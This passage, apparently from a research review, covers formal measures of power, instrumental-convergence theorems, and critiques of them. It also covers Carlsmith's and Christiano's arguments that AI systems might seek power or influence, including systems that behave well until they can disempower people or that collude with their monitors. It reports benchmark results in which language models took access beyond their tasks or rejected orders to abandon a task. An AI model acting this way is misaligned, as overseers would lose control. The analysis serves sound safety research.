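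The formula contains Uⱼ rather than uⱼ because j may be under someone's influence too. For instance, if two players influence each other with f at 1/2, some of the weight each gives to the other comes back to its own utility, so each weights its own utility by 2/3 and the other's by 1/3.

We can then ask how much influence it takes to change an outcome. In De Luca's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperate once each gives the other's utility a weight of more than 1/6. In the gate example, a gatekeeper who wants the traveller to go right will open the gate if the traveller's utility has a weight above 1/5. A traveller at an open gate would go right only if the gatekeeper's utility had a weight above 4/5. These thresholds depend on both players' utilities being on the same scale. If the gatekeeper's utility for the right road were 10 instead of 1, the weight needed to open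 the gate would rise from 1/5 to 5/7. Görlach and Motz's formula would give the same answer in both cases, because it compares each player's utilities only with that player's other utilities.

Acting for someone else can also benefit the person who does it. De Luca describes four peasants who choose how much to work for a landowner, with wages falling as total work rises. The landowner wants more work done. With De Luca's figures, if all four peasants are free, each makes a profit of about 14.4. If one comes under the landowner's influence, with f at 0.8, that peasant works more and the others cut back. The wage falls, but the obedient peasant's profit rises to 21, while the others' falls to 9. Every peasant therefore has a reason to submit, but if all four do, each makes only about 2.8.

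In De Luca's "Lutheran Game", God alone decides whether a person is saved, worth 100 to them, or damned, worth −100. God doesn't care which, and the person can do nothing. God has all the power, but the measure of actual power doesn't capture it because nobody is acting for anyone's sake. De Luca therefore defines the potential power of i over j by how much j's welfare would change as i's attitude to j varied from −1 to 1. God's potential power is 1, the maximum. Görlach and Motz's measure is undefined for God, because an indifferent player has no conflict of interest with anybody. It therefore can't describe the power of an agent that could ruin others but doesn't care what happens to them.

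### Which equilibrium, and which other preferences?

All these calculations require predicting how people would play if their preferences were different. When a game has several equilibria, the calculated power can depend on which one is predicted. In the equilibrium with the stubborn traveller, who goes left even at a shut gate, the traveller's power is 1 and the gatekeeper's is 0, the reverse of the result with a sensible traveller. Görlach and Motz allow for several equilibria by assigning each a probability, which whoever does the calculation has to supply.

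This difficulty arises in a model of a couple who divide their time between paid work and housework. Each wants the other to do the housework. When their wages are equal, the rules treat them alike, but there are several equilibria. The husband has much more power than his wife if social convention selects the equilibrium in which he works full time, but their power is equal if every equilibrium is equally likely.

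Applying the measure to real institutions also requires a good deal of modelling. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) estimates a model of how the European Union's institutions bargain in order to compare their influence on its laws.

In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca objects that Görlach and Motz let the researcher choose which alternative preferences are relevant. This is only partly fair, because their formula uses just the preferences that players actually have, but the researcher still decides who counts as a player. Suppose a fourth country with no say in the alliance's decision would like a response of 0.75. Counting it as a player adds a third replacement preference to the hawk's average and changes the hawk's power from −0.25 to about −0.33, although the negotiations are the same.

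A measure that uses only the players' real preferences can also miss power that a player would have with different preferences. In the cake game, a spiteful player 1 would refuse player 2's proposal, and the cake would go to waste. Görlach and Motz's measure does not capture this power because neither player is spiteful, and because it counts only changes in player 1's own utility, which would be 0 either way.

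De Luca's later measure, which compares the effects of complete friendliness and complete hostility, includes spite. On this measure, the traveller has power over the gatekeeper, because a hostile traveller could go left whatever happened and leave the gatekeeper with 0, while a friendly one would go right and give the gatekeeper 1. The traveller therefore controls the gatekeeper's whole range of payoffs, despite having a power of 0 on Görlach and Motz's measure. De Luca avoids relying on the researcher's discretion by considering only preferences about the players' payoffs. This excludes agents that care about something else, such as keeping a rule or preserving a forest.

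For trained AI systems, both the equilibrium and the alternative preferences are hard to obtain. A system may not play a best response to the agents around it, so an equilibrium could predict its behaviour badly. A neural network also does not usually contain a separate utility function that a researcher could replace. Retraining the system on another agent's rewards might change its abilities and habits as well as its goals, and it might not adopt those rewards as its goals.

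A rougher test would be to change the goal in a language model's instructions, rerun the scenario and see whether the outcome changed. This would measure only the effect of the instructions. If the model had acquired another aim in training, that aim could influence both runs, so a small difference between them would not show that the model had little power.

Görlach and Motz's measure would be undefined if an AI system and its only user had identical goals, even if we fully knew the system's goals. It is also undefined for a gatekeeper with the traveller's utility function. Under De Luca's later measure, this gatekeeper still has a power of 4/10 over the traveller, because the calculation also includes what a hostile gatekeeper would do. To find out what a helpful system could do if its goals changed, we have to consider goals that nobody in the situation currently has.

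## Whether most goals make power worth pursuing

Nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have, so researchers have asked what agents would do under almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the best-known early cases for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same aims. Bostrom's list of these aims, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives it, is self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't fetch coffee if it is destroyed. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because a later version that didn't care about paperclips would make fewer. Tarsney suggests that many, if not all,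 of these aims are forms of power or ways of getting it.

An argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe needs further premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, so a very capable system need not care about people or dislike power. Another is that developers can't be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed an unwanted tendency. The argument also assumes that a very capable system pursuing power would do great harm. The formal work addresses only instrumental convergence itself. Bostrom's definition of it treats the usefulness of aims such as gaining power as implying that many agents will pursue them, while Thorstad treats usefulness and pursuit as separate claims.

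### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues made the starting point precise by counting goals. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose the game can end in only three ways. If the player turns left, a ghost kills them. If they turn right, they can choose to finish at a cherry or an apple. If we ignore the game's usual score and assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in any order, there are six possible assignments.

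| Reward for death | Reward for cherry | Reward for apple | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Turning right is better in four of the six cases. We can also compare the two moves without listing the cases. For any assignment that makes death the best ending, swapping the rewards for death and the cherry makes the cherry the best ending, so right becomes the better move. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left.

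The general theorem applies when an agent chooses between two branches and the larger contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one's final outcomes. For every reward function, the number of permutations that make the larger branch strictly better is at least the number that make the smaller one strictly better. In the paper's claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open, "most" means only this. Designers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, which counts as one final outcome, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. So most permutations give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

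This version of the theorem assumes a perfectly patient agent. Suppose each ending gives its reward at every step from then on, the fruit takes ten steps longer to reach than the ghost, and the discount factor is 0.9. A fruit with a reward of 10 is then worth only about 3.5 to the player at the start, so dying is better whenever its reward is 5 or 10, which makes left the better move in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that holds for any discount factor, but it requires the branches to match in their timing as well as their endings.

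The branch with the most POWER may not be the best branch for most goals. If one branch is worth 10, 0 and 0 under three equally likely goals and another is worth 2 under each, the first has the higher average but is better for only one goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which, for this reason, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They prove that the branch with more POWER is also the better one for most goals when the branches lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other.

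### Agents that don't optimise

The 2021 theorems apply only to agents that find the best possible policy, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a list of rewards, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if swapping settings turns every case where it favours death into one where it favours survival. The argument about swapping rewards then still holds, however the procedure makes its choice.

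A player who always chooses the ending with the lowest reward is retargetable in this sense, and also survives in four of the six cases. One who picks an ending at random survives two-thirds of the time. A player who turns left regardless of the rewards is not retargetable, and always dies. The result therefore depends on how many outcomes each branch offers and whether the choice responds to their rewards, and has little to do with intelligence.

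Turner and Tadepalli also strengthened the counting argument. In the Pac-Man example we can swap death with either the cherry or the apple, and the two swaps never produce the same assignment, so at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death. In general, n such swaps give a ratio of at least n to one. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* applies this to a small environment from the earlier paper with four places where an agent can stay for good, one of them shutdown. The minimum share of permutations that favour avoiding shutdown rises from half to three quarters. In the full game of Pac-Man, which has a huge number of possible endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best choice.

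How many goals favour power depends on what we permute. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player will die unless they climb down a ladder. If we permute rewards over final outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more outcomes. But if we permute rewards over the actions themselves and all five rewards differ, "down" has the highest reward in only a fifth of permutations, so the player usually dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents rewarded for actions less worrying, but also less useful.

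Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards can't make it go elsewhere. A program that can explore three more rooms might stay near the start if a key there were worth more than a sword farther away, and leave if the sword were worth more. They speculate that sufficiently capable training methods will, for most reward settings, produce systems that seek power in the real world. This assumes that changing the reward changes what the trained system aims for, which is a separate question.

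### Comparing positions without knowing the goal

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards arriving step by step. In the model, an agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan produces a probability distribution over final outcomes, which Tarsney calls a lottery. A position's power depends on the set of lotteries available from it.

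Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, no range of utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent can't be indifferent between all outcomes. This "random agent" maximises expected utility and picks at random when options tie. Tarsney offers four definitions of having more power and proves what each implies about the agent's choices.

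| Definition | When one position gives more power than another | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and more | More likely to choose it |
| Interiority | It extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | Certain to choose it |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
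| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose it |

An open gate gives the traveller more power by inclusion than a shut one, because both roads are available instead of only the right-hand one. If no traveller values the two roads equally, half of random travellers prefer the left-hand road and choose the open gate. The other half prefer the right-hand road, which they can take either way, so they choose between open and shut at random. Overall, 75% choose the open gate.

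Interiority requires an advantage that helps with every goal, as money might. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. With more money, it could give its favourite 80% and the others 10% each. Every random agent would accept some risk to get the money. An agent that cares about only one outcome, for instance, would accept up to a 37.5% risk of ending up with nothing. By contrast, a traveller who wants the right road would take no risk to have the gate open.

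Relabelling the outcomes lets us compare more positions, but it weakens the prediction. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, going down offers everything that going up does and one more option. Yet an agent with random preferences is equally likely to go either way, because it goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra option helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

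Many pairs of positions have no ranking on any of the four definitions, and Tarsney proves that no other definition can rank every pair and still predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares the power to prevent one outcome with the power to promote one. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

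| Agent's goal | Utility from preventing one outcome | Utility from promoting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, we need to know which kind of agent is more common. POWER can compare the two options only because it uses a particular distribution of goals. If each outcome's utility is uniform between 0 and 1, both options are worth 0.6 on average, so their POWER is equal even though each agent in the table clearly prefers one of them.

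Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. It includes every lottery that any other position could offer, so no agent that maximises expected utility would do better elsewhere. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. If an agent could give any of the four outcomes a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the agent that is hard to please would get 0.97 instead of 1/2. The agent that is easy to please would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it can already have by ruling out the bad outcome. Tarsney allows for such cases, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up a lot to get it.

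Whether instrumental convergence is informative therefore depends partly on how much power an AI system could hope to get. Tarsney thinks it may not be very informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and seeking more is risky and means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life.

### From an incentive to a catastrophe

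Thorstad mainly objects that none of this shows how far an agent would go to gain power. An agent that avoids shutdown might use the extra time to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

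Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. If eight such states replace death in our Pac-Man example, the best of the ten endings is in Dreamland in 80% of permutations. Either developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all its states are nearly equivalent, in which case we can't predict the agent's behaviour by counting states.

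Permutations also needn't resemble the goals an agent could easily have had. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady and assigning a value of 1 to helping her, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. Helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 permutations of these values. But this doesn't mean that Thorstad came close to becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't change that. Which goals an agent could easily have had depends on how upbringing, or training in the case of an AI, produces values.

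This objection seems right about the counting theorems. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some permutations may be much more likely than others. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Researchers still disagree about how badly training could go wrong. Thorstad grants that small errors are common, and mentions an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any unwatered tomatoes. A catastrophe, however, would require a system to care far too little about disempowering people, or to value something else so much that it outweighed their loss.

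Thorstad doubts that systems with a good understanding of morality would make errors that large. When asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the language model GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but a refusal in conversation is weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task with real opportunities.

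The best reply to Thorstad combines Tarsney's point about near-absolute power with an argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power. If a system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it could have reason to do so without valuing power highly. Suppose it values cooperating at 6 and successfully taking control at 6.1. If the attempt is certain to succeed and has no downside, the extra 0.1 is enough reason to try. With a 5% chance of failing and getting 0, the attempt is worth only about 5.8, so cooperating is better. If there are many ways to succeed, a system that objects to particular methods, such as lying or killing, may also find one that avoids them.

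But this reply works only for agents that don't mind people losing control. If the system loses 1 whenever that happens, taking over is worth 5.1 however easy it is. Thorstad's question about what values training produces therefore still needs an answer, and the answer matters more if takeover would be easy. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid Gallow's criticism of assumptions about random goals by deriving the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence. It still concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

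### When other agents respond

The theorems treat everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, but other agents can notice a bid for power and resist it. Suppose doing nothing is worth 6 to an agent, gaining control is worth 10, and being defeated is worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If doing nothing were worth 9, the chance would have to be above 90%. Others can therefore discourage the attempt by making it less likely to succeed or by giving the agent more to lose.

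Other AI systems could provide some of this resistance. Carlsmith thinks developers might prevent any one system from being able to take over easily, but only by using other powerful systems to monitor and restrict it. Those systems might cooperate with the one they are supposed to watch, or each might independently stop obeying people. Copies of the same model are more likely to share goals, which would make cooperation easier, though each copy might seek power only for itself.

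An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each give way if anyone suggested something different, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different pizzas and refused to give way, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself requires disempowering others.

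An agent can also lose trust by acquiring an option it might misuse. Suppose the traveller has to choose a road in fog, and must pay the gatekeeper a fee of 2 in advance to use the left one. The gatekeeper then spends 1 on repairing the road. If the gate has no lock, the traveller goes left and gets 8, and the gatekeeper makes 1. If the gatekeeper buys a lock, it could shut the gate once the traveller has paid, skip the repairs and keep the full 2. A traveller who expects this takes the right road and gets 6, and the gatekeeper gets nothing, so both are worse off than they would be without the lock.

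Repeated dealings can restore the trust. If the traveller comes every day but would never pay again after finding the gate shut, a gatekeeper with a discount factor above 0.5 does better by leaving the gate open. An agent that expects to deal with someone only once, or that is about to become strong enough not to need them, does not have this reason to hold back.

Extra options can also hurt an agent. In Chicken, a driver can win by visibly tearing off the steering wheel, which removes the option to swerve. We can calculate how much this is worth from the table, which gives one driver's payoffs in the symmetric game.

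| Driver's choice | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving is worth −p and going straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. These are equal when p is 0.1, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight 10% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1. They crash in 1% of games.

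If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other swerves, and the driver without a wheel gets 1 instead of −0.1. The gain depends on the other driver seeing this. If one driver secretly disables the steering and the other still goes straight 10% of the time, that driver's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1, so disabling the steering gains nothing.

If both drivers commit by throwing out their wheels at the same time, they crash and get −10 each. Suppose they play the mixed equilibrium if neither commits, and a driver who hasn't committed swerves if the other has. Then throwing out the wheel is worthwhile only if there is less than about an 11% chance that the other driver is doing the same.

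Chicken doesn't contradict Tarsney's theorems, because the theorems concern the lotteries an agent can bring about rather than the number of actions it can take. The driver without a wheel has one action, which guarantees victory, while the driver with a wheel has two actions, neither of which does. All four of Tarsney's definitions leave these positions unranked. An agent with more actions may not have more control over the outcome when others respond to what it can do.

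### What training might select

Another argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is based on how developers select them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) points out that machine learning searches through a huge number of possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that has influence as a goal and understands its situation has a reason to score well, because developers give more influence to high-scoring systems. Developers can't distinguish it by score alone from a policy whose only goal is to do the task.

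Christiano doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrower target. But training changes policies gradually, and might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to gain by seeking influence. Christiano thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Removing it could be difficult, because giving more influence to systems that seem nice also rewards influence-seekers for seeming nice.

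The argument shows that influence-seekers could survive training, but they will become more common only if they do better than the alternatives. Suppose 1% of candidate policies seek influence, and each round of training multiplies every type's share by its score, then rescales the shares to total 100%. If all types score equally, the influence-seekers stay at 1%, but if they score 100% and the others 90%, they become a majority after 44 rounds. Influence-seekers might have such an advantage if the tests contain errors, because a system that does whatever passes will get full marks, while one that writes only correct code will fail the faulty tests.

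*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) develops this idea and finds that seeking influence is only one of several motives that training could favour. A system might do equally well because it wants high reward, because it has a distant goal and needs to survive training to pursue it, or because it has learned narrow habits that happen to work. Which motive develops also depends on what the system learned before reinforcement learning and on how simple each motive is to represent. Current models probably don't cheat in some ways that training would have rewarded, just because they never tried them during training.

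"Influence" in this model means a motive's effect on what the AI does once it is in use, which is much narrower than power over people. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how seeking this kind of influence could lead to power over people. As a test, developers might offer a system a high reward for misbehaving. A system that wants reward would accept, which reveals the problem, while an influence-seeker, which wants to remain in use, would refuse. Developers who remove every system that fails the test may therefore be left with influence-seekers. These might behave well until they were capable enough to disempower people, after which nobody could remove them.

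The same piece suggests that a system might first seek influence as a means to a distant goal, then lose that goal because it made no difference in training, and come to want influence for its own sake. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model leaves out an important process, in which a system might change its motives by reflecting on them.

### What must hold before an agent seeks power

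Carlsmith's essay sets out the conditions an AI system would have to meet before it sought power in the way that worries people. Some conditions concern its ability to act as an agent. It must be able to make plans, its plans must determine what it does, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider seeking power as an option. A language model that can describe a plan for taking over a company does not meet these conditions if no such plan guides its behaviour.

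Other conditions concern the system's motives. It must care about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. If it cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, breaking into other computers for extra processing power may take too long to be worthwhile.

Finally, seeking power must be better, by the system's own standards, than the best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company, with about an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she has to spend her life on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The usefulness of the money is only one of these considerations.

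Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motives, or come close, because a good automated employee has to plan and care about results, sometimes over several years. Whether seeking power would be worthwhile for such a system is much less clear. Developers can influence this by changing what the system wants or what it can do. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult.

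## What agents do in experiments

When one agent gains power, another can lose it, even if neither cares about the other's goals. To see how often this happens, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo calculated the POWER of two agents that share a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in *Instrumental convergence* (2022).

Harris and Suo draw many random reward functions. For each one, the human finds its best policy while the AI moves at random. They then freeze the human's policy, give the AI a reward function, and let it find its best policy against that fixed policy. They train the human first because they assume a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed.

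With H for the human and A for the AI, each agent's POWER in a joint position s is

POWERᴴ(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[Vᴴ(s, γ | πᴴ, πᴬ) − Rᴴ(s)]

POWERᴬ(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[Vᴬ(s, γ | πᴬ, πᴴ) − Rᴬ(s)]

where V is the agent's expected return when both follow the policies π they have learned, R is its reward for the starting position, and E averages over pairs of reward functions. The main text of the posts has Rᴬ in the first formula, probably by mistake, since the technical appendix has Rᴴ.

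The AI's policy is the best one available against this human, so its POWER measures how well it could do, as in Turner's definition. The human's policy was the best one before the AI started pursuing goals, and the human can't revise it. The human's POWER can fall because the human has lost options or because this policy is outdated.

### Two agents on a small grid

On a three-by-three grid, two agents can each be on any of the nine squares, including the same one, so there are 81 joint positions. Each agent has a random reward between 0 and 1 for every joint position.

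If the two agents always have the same reward function, their POWER is identical in every position, because they receive the same rewards at the same time. The human then benefits from the AI's freedom. Their POWER is 0.921 when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner, but 0.914 when they swap places. The centre is more useful to the AI because only the AI has learned to respond to the other agent.

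If the agents' goals are independent, the human's POWER falls as the AI's options grow. The human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI also has more POWER in the centre, but the human's position barely affects the AI's POWER. Across the 81 positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, although the correlation between their goals is 0. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

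A smaller example shows how unrelated goals can have this effect. Suppose a traveller takes one of two roads while an AI stands at either a mill or a bridge. Each of the four combinations gives the traveller and the AI separate random rewards between 0 and 1. The traveller learned while the AI chose its place at random, so the traveller takes the road with the higher average reward for them. The AI then picks the place that gives it the higher reward. In a comparison case, the AI can stand only at the mill.

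| | AI has one place to stand | AI has two places to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's POWER, identical goals | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Traveller's POWER, independent goals | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| AI's POWER, independent goals | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With independent goals, the second place raises the AI's POWER by 0.17 and lowers the traveller's by 0.05. The AI gains nothing from the traveller's loss, which occurs because the AI moves to pursue its own goals and the traveller can no longer plan around where it will be.

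This happens only because the traveller's reward depends on where the AI stands. If it depended only on the road, the AI's second option would not harm the traveller. In Harris and Suo's experiments, each agent's reward also depends on the other's position, so when the AI moves one square, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own square, and the agents could pass through each other, the correlation between their POWER would be 0. So "by default" is too strong, because two strangers with unrelated goals in a large city, for example, mostly don't care where the other is standing.

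Harris and Suo also studied goals that partly agree. To get a correlation of 0.2 between the agents' goals, for example, they used identical reward functions 20% of the time and independent ones otherwise. When the goals had a correlation of about 0.2, the correlation between the agents' POWER rose to 0. The 0.2 figure depends on this way of mixing goals, and correlation is a crude measure of agreement. Two agents' goals could agree about most outcomes even if the AI's favourite outcome, which it would steer towards, was the human's worst.

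### Blocking a corridor

In the third post in the series, the agents move through a maze with 31 open squares, again with independent goals. The post compares short-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.1, to far-sighted ones, with a factor of 0.99. It also adds a rule that the agents can't occupy the same square, so one can block the other.

| Agents | Correlation of POWER if they can overlap | Correlation of POWER if they can't |
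|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Among short-sighted agents, the rule against overlapping reduces the conflict. Two agents on neighbouring squares get in each other's way, so both have more POWER when they keep apart. In one comparison, the human stays on the same square while the AI is either next to it in a corridor or farther away at a junction. When the agents can overlap, the human has more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because the AI has fewer options there. When they can't overlap, the AI in the corridor blocks the human's path, so the human has less POWER than with the AI at the junction (0.640 against 0.651).

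Far-sighted agents come into greater conflict under the same rule. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI has the most POWER when the human is inside and the AI is close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER is unusually low in the same positions. This pattern appeared abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9, which surprised them. The AI valued being able to trap the human, but standing at the exit also restricts the AI. Harris later observed that the AI did better by keeping its own options open than by actually blocking the human.

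Only the corridor result clearly shows the AI benefiting from the human's lack of options. In the other results, the human's loss is mostly a side effect of the AI's freedom. The study doesn't record which positions the agents move to, so the correlations measure how far the agents' incentives conflict on average, not how often agents seek power.

Harris and Suo describe their results as examples rather than a systematic study, and report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They concede that the AI always dominates, and think this is a useful model of the distant future but not of a period when people can still adapt. The AI knows the human's policy perfectly, while the human never considers that there might be an AI. The model therefore can't be used to study a case one reader raised, in which two agents both want to build the same house. If neither could be sure what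 the other was thinking, each might hoard materials to make sure the house got built, and they could end up fighting despite having the same goal.

Real rewards are also less evenly spread than the study's random ones. If only a few places in the maze were worth reaching, the agents might compete fiercely for them, or hardly at all if they wanted different places.

### Giving language models a chance to take more

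We can't calculate a language model's POWER in this way, because its possible goals and their probabilities are unknown. Researchers instead give the model a task and measure how much power it acquires. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark did this with text adventure games. It labelled the economic, physical and social power that an agent's choices gained and compared the totals with those of a player who chose at random. But an agent whose character needs an army to finish the story will gain a lot of power just by playing well.

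Researchers can also ask a model about its goals. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing information from a model's context in its parameters, uses a second model to score answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they express a desire for power. The grader's instructions are to look for answers that either show a desire for power or acknowledge the value of having it. An answer might therefore score higher just because it correctly states that influence is useful.

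SysAdmin, which tests language models as computer administrators, avoids the problem with adventure games by counting only what a model takes beyond what its task requires. Azarm and colleagues gave each of seven models a series of ten tasks, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 attempts. No prompt told the models to take extra access. Some prompts warned the model that the developers would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Others warned that someone would check its work for shortcuts.

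The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 attempts as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all attempts. The threat of termination alone did not raise the rate. Of the 700 attempts in each condition, the grader flagged 14 with no warnings, 7 with only the threat, 15 with only the warning about shortcuts and 15 with both. There were too few flags to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but there was no sign that models sought power to save themselves.

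| Model | Power-seeking, corrected for grading errors | Average score for resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost half of the flagged attempts, but this may reflect confusion more than ambition. It could see the names of later tasks, took them as permission to start, and guessed what they required. Grok 4 Fast had the fewest flagged attempts, partly because it usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

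Power-seeking was more common when models struggled. It occurred in 8.7% of attempts that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The link remained among attempts at the same task, so it was not just that some tasks were both harder and more tempting. A model that has run out of ordinary methods has more reason to look for extra access, but a confused model would also take more turns and do more things nobody asked for.

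The last column of the table shows how often models refused to abandon their task, which many people would also call power-seeking. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert containing an order to abandon its task and a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers scored these refusals as resistance to a change of goal, separately from power-seeking, even though their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination.

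Counting the refusals would move Claude Opus 4.6 from one of the less worrying models to the most worrying. But the alert arrived as an ordinary user message, and the model refused on the grounds that an impostor might have stolen the code. A careful human administrator might refuse for the same reason. Before counting the refusals, we would need to know whether the model would also refuse an alert it had no reason to doubt.

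To test the grader, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges, expand its role and persist when told to stop. The grader flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can recognise blatant power-seeking but not that it would catch subtle power-seeking. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the attempts the grader had cleared, and assumed the rest were harmless too.

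### Able to influence, or inclined to

Unlike SysAdmin, which tests what models tend to do without being told, most experiments on influence test what models can do when told to try. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and several groups of people could change opinions on British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

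| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

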